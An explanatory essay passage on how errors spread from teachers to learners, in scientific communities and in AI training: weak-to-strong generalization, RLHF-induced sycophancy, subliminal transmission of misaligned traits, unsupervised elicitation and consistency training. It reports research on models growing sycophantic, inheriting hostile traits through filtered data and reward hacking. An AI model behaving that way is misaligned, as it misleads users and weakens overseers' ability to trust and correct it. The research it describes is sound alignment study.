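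*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this advantage of limited communication, known as the Zollman effect, depends on the problem being very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, so the new treatment would look worse than the old one in about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients. If the new treatment worked 52.5% of the time, that would fall to about 5%.

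When Rosenstock and colleagues simulated ten researchers with batches of 1,000 trials, the ring's advantage over the complete network was under two percentage points once the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank with larger batches and larger communities. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring always reached it but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

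Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation" in the abstract of their preprint. The published version is milder, because sparse networks were never noticeably less accurate and nobody knows which real communities face problems as hard as Zollman's. It recommends other remedies, such as requiring more data before anyone drops a theory, or having some researchers persist with an unpromising one. These keep the alternative theory under study without hiding results from anyone.

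In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) writes that diversity helps a group on difficult problems and matters little on easy ones. Having fewer links between researchers can preserve diversity, as can stubbornness and even confirmation bias, but many of these delay agreement or split the community into camps. Individuals may not maintain diversity on their own, because the person who tests an unpromising idea bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. In several laboratory experiments, groups searching for the best solution to a problem sometimes did better when their members saw less of one another's work.

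The model also covers only random error. Every researcher's results are drawn from the true success rate, so they mislead only by bad luck. In a 2010 follow-up paper, Zollman used stomach ulcers as an example, with Eddy Palmer's failed search for bacteria as the misleading result. But Palmer's error was systematic, so other researchers using his stain would also have missed the bacteria, even if they had worked in isolation.

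### Learning only from the previous learner

Textbook errors often spread through people who never test the claim. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out what happens to a belief as it passes along a chain of such learners. The first learner sees some data, adopts a hypothesis and uses it to produce data for the second learner, who does the same for the third. Psychologists call this iterated learning. The paper is about how languages change, but its proof applies to any set of hypotheses.

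All the learners share a prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. The prior reflects anything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as other knowledge or a limited memory, so it need not be innate. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the data into a posterior, the updated probability of each hypothesis. Learners then sample from the posterior, so a learner who gives a hypothesis a probability of 69% adopts it 69% of the time.

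Take two hypotheses, one true and one false, with a prior of 0.2 on the true one. Each teacher gives the pupil one example, which has a 90% chance of supporting whatever the teacher believes. The pupil's posterior for the truth is:

- after an example that supports the truth: (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.692
- after an example that supports the falsehood: (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.027

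The chance that the pupil adopts the truth therefore depends on the teacher:

- if the teacher holds the truth: 0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027 = 62.6%
- if the teacher holds the falsehood: 0.1 × 0.692 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 9.4%

If many such chains run in parallel, applying these two figures repeatedly gives the share of learners who believe the truth at each step.

| Learner in the chain | First teacher held the truth | First teacher held the falsehood |
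|---|---|---|
| 1st | 62.6% | 9.4% |
| 2nd | 42.7% | 14.3% |
| 3rd | 32.1% | 17.0% |
| 5th | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| 10th | 20.1% | 20.0% |

Both columns settle at 20%, which is the prior, because the first teacher's knowledge enters the chain only once, while the prior influences every learner. The share then stays there, since the weighted average of the two cases is 0.2 × 62.6% + 0.8 × 9.4% = 20%. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain settles at the prior for any number of hypotheses, as long as it can eventually get from each hypothesis to every other.

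Better teaching only delays the result. If the examples are 99% reliable, the first teacher's influence halves about every eleven learners instead of with each learner, but the share still ends at 20%. A chain of learners moves towards the truth only if the learners were already inclined to believe it.

The result depends on how learners choose between hypotheses. If they always pick the more probable one instead of sampling, learners in this case believe whatever the data support, and in the long run half of them hold the true hypothesis. If their prior for the truth were below 0.1, no single example could persuade them of it, and even the first pupil would reject it. Griffiths and Kalish show that for such learners the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of data that teachers pass on.

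### Adding observations of the world

Researchers usually have evidence of their own besides what they learn from teachers. Suppose each learner in the same scenario also observes the world directly, each observation is 90% reliable, and the learner gives the teacher's example the same weight as an observation. The table compares the long-run result with that of someone who has no teacher.

| Observations of the world per learner | Learners who hold the truth, without a teacher | In the long run, with a teacher |
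|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 63% | 57% |
| Two | 81% | 85% |
| Three | 89% | 93% |

Giving each learner a single observation raises the share who hold the truth from 20% to 57%. The teachers contribute surprisingly little, and with one observation per learner they do harm. Only 57% of teachers then hold the truth, so their examples support it about 56% of the time, but pupils treat those examples as 90% reliable.

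Knowledge accumulates much faster if teachers also pass on how sure they are. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier comparison by Beppu and Griffiths. When learners passed on only examples, the last in the chain did no better than people who had learned from the world alone. When each learner passed on a complete set of probabilities, the next in effect inherited every earlier observation, and the chain converged on the truth. With one observation per learner in the example above, about 97% of those fifth in the chain would believe the truth.

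Teachers normally pass on something between these extremes. Whalen and colleagues tested one such case with 927 people recruited online. Each participant had to decide which of eight blocks were "blickets". They saw two, four or six of the blocks tested on a machine that lit up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% of the time otherwise. They also saw the previous participant's verdict on all eight, but not how sure that person was. Accuracy generally improved over the first few participants, but in most conditions it soon levelled off, especially when the categories were hard to learn and people saw few tests.

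This is why dropping the "perhaps" from the estimate of ten glial cells for every neuron was more serious than it looks. Readers who saw only the number could not tell that a few careful counts should outweigh it.

The world can also influence what a chain of learners passes on, through the things they have to describe. In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) asked people to learn invented names for squares that varied in size and shade, then used their answers to teach the next person. The names came to mark size when the squares fell into distinct sizes, and shade when they fell into distinct shades. The contrast was clear, though each set of squares had only two chains of 20 people.

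### Three ways out

Stronger evidence helps in all three models. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, it helps only if senior scientists use it when they choose their successors. In Zollman's model, larger batches of patients make it much less important who talks to whom. In iterated learning, new evidence helps only if it comes from outside the chain of learners, whether they are people or AI models trained on one another's output.

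Diversity has a more mixed effect. In Zollman's model, researchers need diversity only until they have tested the new treatment thoroughly. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, the better theory's supporters also have to be concentrated in one place. Suppose a field has a power of 35%, and 100 of its 1,000 senior scientists hold the better theory. That 10% is well below the 37% they need, so their theory will disappear. But if 80 of them work at an institute with 120 senior scientists that makes its own appointments, they are a majority there and will take it over. The same arrangement would protect a worse theory elsewhere, so it preserves disagreement but doesn't resolve it. In iterated learning without observations, starting many separate chains doesn't help, because each drifts to the same prior.

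One person who tests an idea everyone else has given up on can sometimes get a field to check its beliefs against the world again. David Bohm, for example, built a theory with hidden variables when most physicists thought von Neumann had proved that impossible.

New observations help a community abandon a false theory only if they favour the truth on average. All the calculations above assume that they do. Suppose instead that a faulty stain makes each observation point the wrong way 90% of the time, and that learners pass on their complete probabilities. The share of learners who hold the truth then falls from 20% to under 1% by the fifth learner, and each learner is more confident than the last. More observations with the same stain would make this worse, so the learners would need a different method, as Palmer did.

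## What does a model learn from a teacher that makes mistakes?

A model can learn errors from wrong labels, much as biologists can from a faulty stain, but which labels are wrong matters more than how many. Suppose a student model is trained to tell whether film reviews are favourable, and 30% of its labels are wrong.

If the errors are random, about 70% of the labels for any kind of review are still right, so a student that learns the most common label for each kind will be right almost every time. The most common label is wrong about 1.7% of the time when there are 25 reviews of a kind, and less than once in 10,000 times when there are 101.

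Now suppose the teacher takes sarcasm literally. It mislabels all the sarcastic reviews, which make up 30% of the total, and gets the rest right. A student that can recognise sarcasm will fit these labels perfectly by giving the wrong answer to every sarcastic review. It will be right 70% of the time, and training it on more reviews labelled by this teacher won't improve that.

| | Random errors | Errors on sarcasm |
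|---|---|---|
| Student agrees with the teacher's labels | 70% | 100% |
| Student is right | nearly 100% | 70% |

A developer who could test the students only against the teacher's labels would pick the worse one.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The experiment that gave weak-to-strong generalization its name came from OpenAI in 2023. The researchers expected that people would one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked in three steps:

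1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task. This was the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labelled new examples, making its usual mistakes, and they fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. This was the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. They called this result the ceiling.

They scored each student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

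- PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 70% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. In the film-review example, where the ceiling is 100%, the PGR is close to 1 when the teacher's errors are random and 0 when they are on sarcasm.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the margin varied widely.

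| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people prefer | usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

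The poor result on the last task matters most, because developers use such predictions to train assistants on human feedback.

Burns and colleagues got better results on chess by passing labels up through models of intermediate size, each teaching the next. Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners drifted towards what the learners were already inclined to believe. A chain of increasingly capable models may improve for the same reason, if each model is more inclined than the last to pick good moves.

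### How much did the student already know?

Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong student has learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the weak teacher only has to show it which task to do. For example, a model that has read millions of reviews can already tell praise from complaint, and a few thousand imperfect labels are enough to show it that the developer wants it to sort reviews that way.

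PGR combines what the student learned from the teacher with what it already knew. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested students before and after training. In one family of models, the teacher answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and the largest student answered 73.8% correctly before training. Training on the teacher's labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, while training on correct labels raised it to 81.2%. These figures give a PGR of 0.83, although the teacher's labels added less than one percentage point.

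In another model family, the weak labels improved accuracy far more. The teacher was right on 52.6% of the questions, yet training on its labels raised the largest student from 79.4% to 86.0%, close to the 87.0% it reached with correct labels. Prior knowledge therefore explains why these students start ahead of their teachers, but not why a teacher that is wrong nearly half the time can improve them further.

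A student might also have seen the test questions, or similar ones, in pretraining. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in an image test by using students pretrained on unlabelled pictures, which had therefore never seen the category names. The students then learned from labels produced by an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The better student reached 64.2% accuracy, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42.

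### Errors the student cannot copy

A student may also improve on its teacher because it cannot reproduce all the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher estimates the weight of one, two and three identical sacks, and the student can learn only straight lines. The student's predictions below lie on the straight line closest to the teacher's labels.

| Sacks | True weight (kg) | Teacher's label | Student's prediction |
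|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 31 |

The teacher's errors are +2, −1 and +2, so its average squared error is (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3. The student is 1 kilo too high each time, so its average squared error is 1. The average squared difference between student and teacher, called the misfit, is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. The student's gain over the teacher is 3 − 1 = 2, which equals the misfit.

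Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this:

- student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem, treating each possible set of predictions as a point and the squared error as the squared distance between two points. The student can reach only some of the points, and training takes it to the reachable point closest to the teacher. If the truth is reachable and the reachable points form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), then the angle at the student's point between the teacher and the truth is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

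A developer can measure the misfit without an answer key, but can infer the size of the improvement from it only if the student could represent the truth, and the labels can't show whether it could. If the sacks really weighed 12, 19 and 32 kilos, the teacher would be perfect and the same misfit of 2 would be the student's error. The convexity condition holds when developers train only a model's last layer, but generally not when they adjust the whole network. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result from numbers to classification.

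*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions on the data under which a student corrects its teacher's labels. Roughly, a wrong label is easy to correct if many examples that the student treats as similar have the right one, because the student would have to distinguish between them to copy the mistake. If a teacher mislabels only the occasional sarcastic review, the student still sees many similar reviews with correct labels, but it sees none if the teacher mislabels them all.

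### Why more labels can make the student worse

Burns and colleagues found that students first learned the task and then the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy at predicting people's preferences often rose and then began to fall during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05 on that task and about 0.15 on the language tasks, but they needed correct labels to find the peak.

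Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can beat its teacher even if it is no more capable and doesn't stop training early. In their simplest case, teacher and student are linear models with the same number of coefficients, p, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student learns from m examples that the teacher labelled.

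If m is at least p, the examples determine every coefficient, and the student copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, the student loses some of the teacher's knowledge and some of its error. It tends to keep more of what the teacher learned about the features that vary most in the data, where the teacher's estimates are less noisy. The student can therefore lose more error than knowledge, but only if m is in a suitable range. If the data vary equally in every direction, the student loses both in the same proportion and never beats the teacher.

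This differs from the film-review example, where more labels removed the effect of random errors, because those errors varied unpredictably from one review to the next. A trained model gives the same wrong answer every time for the same input, so with more of its labels, the student learns the model's mistakes more exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments with language models in which adding labels from the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger.

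These accounts can all be true at once. All except prior knowledge depend on something that stops the student from copying its teacher completely. Limited capacity alone can't explain this, because Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, even though a larger network could represent more of those errors.

They also made copying easy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's verdict, so a student could match the labels just by repeating it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. In another test, they compared two equally accurate sets of labels. Students did much better than the labels when the errors were random, but hardly any better when the errors came from a model they could imitate exactly.

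Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may predict human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their results could be too optimistic about learning from human teachers.

### The more accurate teacher can be the worse one

If a student copies only some of a teacher's errors, the teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Suppose the student that learns straight lines has two more teachers, and the true weights are 10, 20 and 30 kilos.

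| | Labels | Teacher's average squared error | Student's predictions | Student's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 11, 18, 31 | 2 | 10, 20, 30 | 0 |
| Teacher B | 11, 21, 31 | 1 | 11, 21, 31 | 1 |

Teacher B is more accurate than Teacher A, but its errors follow a straight line, so the student, which fits a straight line, learns all of them. Teacher A's errors are larger, but the student can't reproduce them because no straight line fits them.

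*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes how errors from any number of teachers affect a student whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Only the part of a teacher's error that survives the student's training matters. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. In simulations, the rank correlation between teachers' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no pattern and 0.34 when they did (1 would mean identical rankings).

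Li and Cai also show that no amount of unlabelled data can settle which teacher to prefer. They construct two situations in which the teachers' labels and the students' predictions are the same, but the truth differs, and so does the best choice of teacher. Comparing the teachers reveals where they disagree, but not an error they all share. A limited number of correct labels can settle the choice, and the number needed depends on how many teachers there are, not on the size of the student.

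Their proofs cover only squared error and linear students, and all their experiments use artificial data. It is still an open question how often the more accurate of two language models is the worse teacher.

### When raters like to hear agreement

People who rate a model's answers are also its teachers, and some of their errors are systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites research in which people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Training on such ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users even when they are wrong.

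In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Developers first train a reward model to score answers so that the difference between two scores reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other. They then train the assistant to give higher-scoring answers, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. A number β measures how strongly this training favours high scores. In the ideal case, the training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

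Suppose that a user states a false belief. The assistant agrees 30% of the time before this training and corrects the user 70% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, the result is:

- odds of agreeing after training = (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.6 / 0.4)^β

| β | Assistant agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
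| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

No rater wanted an assistant that agrees 96% of the time. Adding more raters would not help, because their preference for agreement is a systematic error. Taking a majority vote would make the error worse, as it did for the three graders who each erred 60% of the time.

The assistant's own knowledge partly protects it. If it agreed with the false belief 1% of the time beforehand, a β of 5 would raise this to just 7%. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this shifted the assistant's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting just enough from the scores of agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising.

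OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, so it does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

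Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it scored well on tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the users' approval over the testers' concerns. That approval was a poor independent check, because a preference for agreement would have affected both the trial and the training ratings in the same way. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

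*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that the conditions in which people rate answers can bias all the raters in the same direction. The usual check, whether raters agree, would then miss the bias, just as it would miss a mistake that graders had all copied from one teacher.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A student can also inherit a trait from its teacher when the training examples have no visible connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026).

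Researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers containing anything except numbers and punctuation, kept 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The same method worked for all ten animals and trees in the main experiment, and numbers from a teacher without such an instruction had no comparable effect.

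More worrying traits passed on too. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on computer code with security flaws, training known to make models behave badly in general. The teacher then wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions with the correct answer and removed any that another model judged suspicious. A student trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile replies to about 8% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and some of these replies endorsed eliminating humanity. Students of normal teachers gave harmful or hostile replies less than 1% of the time.

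Every final answer in that training set was correct, so checking them against an answer key would have found no errors. But the evidence is more about preferences and behavior than false beliefs. In the version where the student was trained on numbers from the badly behaved teacher, it made only 2% more false statements on a standard test of truthfulness.

The effect generally requires teacher and student to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues tried several pairs of different models and found transmission only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share an origin. If the numbers had contained a subtle reference to owls, other models should have picked it up too. Showing the model the same numbers in its prompt, without training on them, also had no effect.

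A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why it matters that the teacher and student share a starting point. Both begin with u and v at 0. A model's preference for owls is u, and the number it outputs is u + v. Giving the teacher a preference for owls raises its u to 1, so it outputs 1 instead of 0. The student is then trained to output 1. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each of them to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it was trained only on a number. In a model with a different starting point, the weights that affect the numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

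Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step of training the student to imitate the teacher's output, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher. The theorem does not give the size of the effect after thousands of steps.

The effect may be small in many ordinary cases. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiments on models whose weights are public. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. For a teacher with a preference for wolves, the student named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after training with an addition of rank 32, and 10.3%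 with rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

The result also depended on the wording around the question. The 50.4% figure comes from tests that began with the same system prompt as the training examples, a sentence telling the model its name and maker. Without that sentence, the figure fell to 12.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way for traits to spread. Their evidence is good for the public models they tested, but they could not examine the OpenAI models behind the most striking results because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA also can't be the whole explanation, since Cloud and colleagues found the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student network learned to match some of its teacher's spare outputs on random images, without ever seeing a digit or a digit's label.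 It could then recognise digits accurately if the two networks had started out the same or had first been trained to behave alike.

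## Can a model find its teacher's mistakes without the answers?

A student model that simply imitates its teacher's labels avoids only the mistakes it can't copy. Developers could remove more of the mistakes if they knew which labels to distrust, and they can look for signs of unreliable labels without having the correct answers.

The student may already disagree with a label before training. Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the untrained student on 80%, and their errors are independent:

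- both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- both wrong: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
- share of agreed labels that are right: 0.56 / 0.62 = 90%

If developers train the student only on the teacher's labels that it agrees with, the share of wrong labels falls from 30% to 10%. They lose 38% of the examples, but unlabelled questions are usually easy to replace. The gain depends on the student and teacher making errors independently. If the teacher also fails on every question the student gets wrong, the two agree on 90% of the questions, and 22% of the agreed labels are wrong.

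The student's own answers may also change when they shouldn't. Developers can test for this by rewording a question, or by asking which of two replies is better and then swapping their order. A student that picks the first reply both times is responding to the order. These tests, like Regnault's comparability test for thermometers, can't expose a mistake that is the same every time.

Finally, developers can compare a label with those of similar examples. A language model represents each text as a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content tend to have similar numbers. If a film review is labelled "unfavourable" but the reviews with the most similar numbers are all labelled "favourable", the label is suspect. This won't help if the teacher has mislabelled a whole group of similar texts, such as all the sarcastic reviews.

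### Labels that support one another

Developers can also leave out the teacher. In unsupervised elicitation, they give a pretrained model questions without labels and try to draw out what it already knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that best predict one another. It gives each set a score:

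- score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, a program hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the results. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be true, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct. α sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions.

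One of the paper's illustrations has two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair disagrees on whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second on whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is. Each pair needs one "true" and one "false". Suppose the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9 when the labels favour honesty and correct code, 0.6 when they favour lying and cheating, and 0.2 when they favour honesty and cheating. The four logarithms sum to −0.4, −2.0 and −6.4 respectively, so the first set scores highest. The second set is also fairly coherent, and it scores lower only because of what the model learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining.

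Nobody can score every possible set of labels for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. It picks another example and adds the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. It resolves any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if that gives a better score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

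Because the search can revisit earlier labels, accuracy fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the final labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on labels from people or the benchmark.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with the comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
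| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) |

They also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

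*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that the search can find correct answers without labels because pretraining has already taught the model which answers tend to go together. The paper proves that the search has the best worst-case guarantee when its starting expectations are closest to the process that produced the true answers. ICM therefore works when the model already tends to favor the true answers.

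Some of ICM's success may have simpler explanations. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked a model for its answers, put those answers into the next prompt as examples, and asked again. Simple methods like this, combined with a check for contradictions, performed nearly as well as training on correct labels for the maths problems and the choice between replies.

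They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the choice between replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. A developer without an answer key would not have known to stop at the peak. On the misconceptions task, they report that the rule for contradictions used the true labels, because it required answers to share a label if their true labels matched. A model that recognized one answer as plainly false could then infer that others were false too, so part of the 90.9% may come from leaked labels.

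### Coherent and false

The most coherent set of labels can be useless. If every example is labeled "true", each label is easy to predict from the rest. The rule against contradictions is meant to exclude this solution. Without that rule, the search almost always ended in this solution when the task was to pick the better reply.

ICM also can't find a standard that the model has no reason to use. Wen and colleagues built a set of paired poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM's accuracy was no higher than chance. ICM had no way to learn this preference, which a few labels could have conveyed.

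A more worrying failure occurs when the labels follow a real pattern other than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods tested by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They did not test ICM, but they did test the repeated prompting that had done nearly as well.

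They also used statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. When they asked for accuracy, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Such labels predict one another well, so they would pass a coherence check. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their summary of the work, adds that repeated prompting ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct, although these were value judgements with no correct answer.

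Repeated training for consistency can make such errors worse. Suppose a model answers a question three times, its developers train it to give the majority answer, and they repeat this. If the training works perfectly, the model's chance of being right changes as follows.

| Rounds of training | Question it usually gets right | Question it usually gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% |
| 1 | 78% | 35% |
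| 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 96% | 20% |

The model becomes more consistent on both questions but more accurate on only one. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found something similar when they gave 108 test models deliberate faults and tried seven kinds of consistency training. The training usually reduced reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task), and the two most effective methods did so in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs.

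Africa and Mani argue that consistency training weakens faults that come and go with the wording and strengthens stable ones. Their tests complicate this explanation, because training a model on its own answers, without selecting the consistent ones, produced much of the reduction in unstable faults.

### Nine agents and a scoreboard

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found far better ways for a model to learn from a weak teacher than its researchers had. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion weights as the teacher and another with 4 billion as the student. The student had to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, the task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst.

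Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each could train models, share its findings and code with the others, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, so the student did almost as well as one trained on correct labels.

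The server calculated the PGR from the true labels. The student never saw those labels, but the agents learned from every submission which methods worked, so their search for a method depended on the true labels even though the student's training did not. Anyone supervising a model on questions nobody can answer would have no such server. They would have to find a method on questions with known answers and hope that it also works on the others, so how well the methods transfer matters more than the 0.97.

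### A probe that checks both orders

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, starts from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a technique published in 2022. CCS trains a probe, which is a simple formula that reads a verdict from a model's internal numbers. On its own CCS had done much worse than ICM, with 53% accuracy against 68% on the choice between replies. The agents' method uses it to decide which of the teacher's labels to believe:

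1. It shows the student each pair of replies in both orders, and looks for a formula that gives confident and opposite verdicts for the two orders.
2. This formula separates the replies into two groups without showing which group is better. The method picks the reading that agrees with the teacher on most examples.
3. It trains the student briefly on the teacher's labels, drawing mostly on examples where the probe and the teacher agree.
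4. It makes small random changes to the student's weights, and moves the weights in whichever direction makes its verdicts more confident and more consistent on 200 unlabelled examples.
5. It repeats all this from 16 random starting points and averages the students' predictions, leaving out extreme values.

The fourth step needs a score. Let p be the probability that the student prefers the first reply, and q the probability that it prefers whichever reply comes first after the swap. A consistent student has q = 1 − p, so the score for one pair is:

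- score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. Here are three possible students, for a pair where the better reply originally comes first.

| Student | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better reply in both orders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Picks whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Picks the worse reply in both orders | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

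The score penalizes a student whose verdicts depend on the order, but it is equally high for a student that is always wrong and one that is always right. Only the teacher's labels, used in the second and third steps, distinguish the two. A weak teacher can be enough, because its labels need to be right only more often than not to show whether the student's verdicts need to be reversed.

### Estimating how often the teacher is wrong

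Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as a noisy channel, the communications engineering term for a line that sometimes garbles the message. If developers know how often the teacher gets a label wrong, they can use Bayes' rule to combine the label with the student's own prediction.

Say the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher picks B. On examples like this one, the teacher picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better:

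- chance that A is better = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 70%

The student then trains on a label of 70% for A, even though the teacher chose B. If the teacher were more reliable on such examples, picking B 10% of the time when A is better and 90% when B is better, the label would be 31% for A, so it would favor B, as the teacher did.

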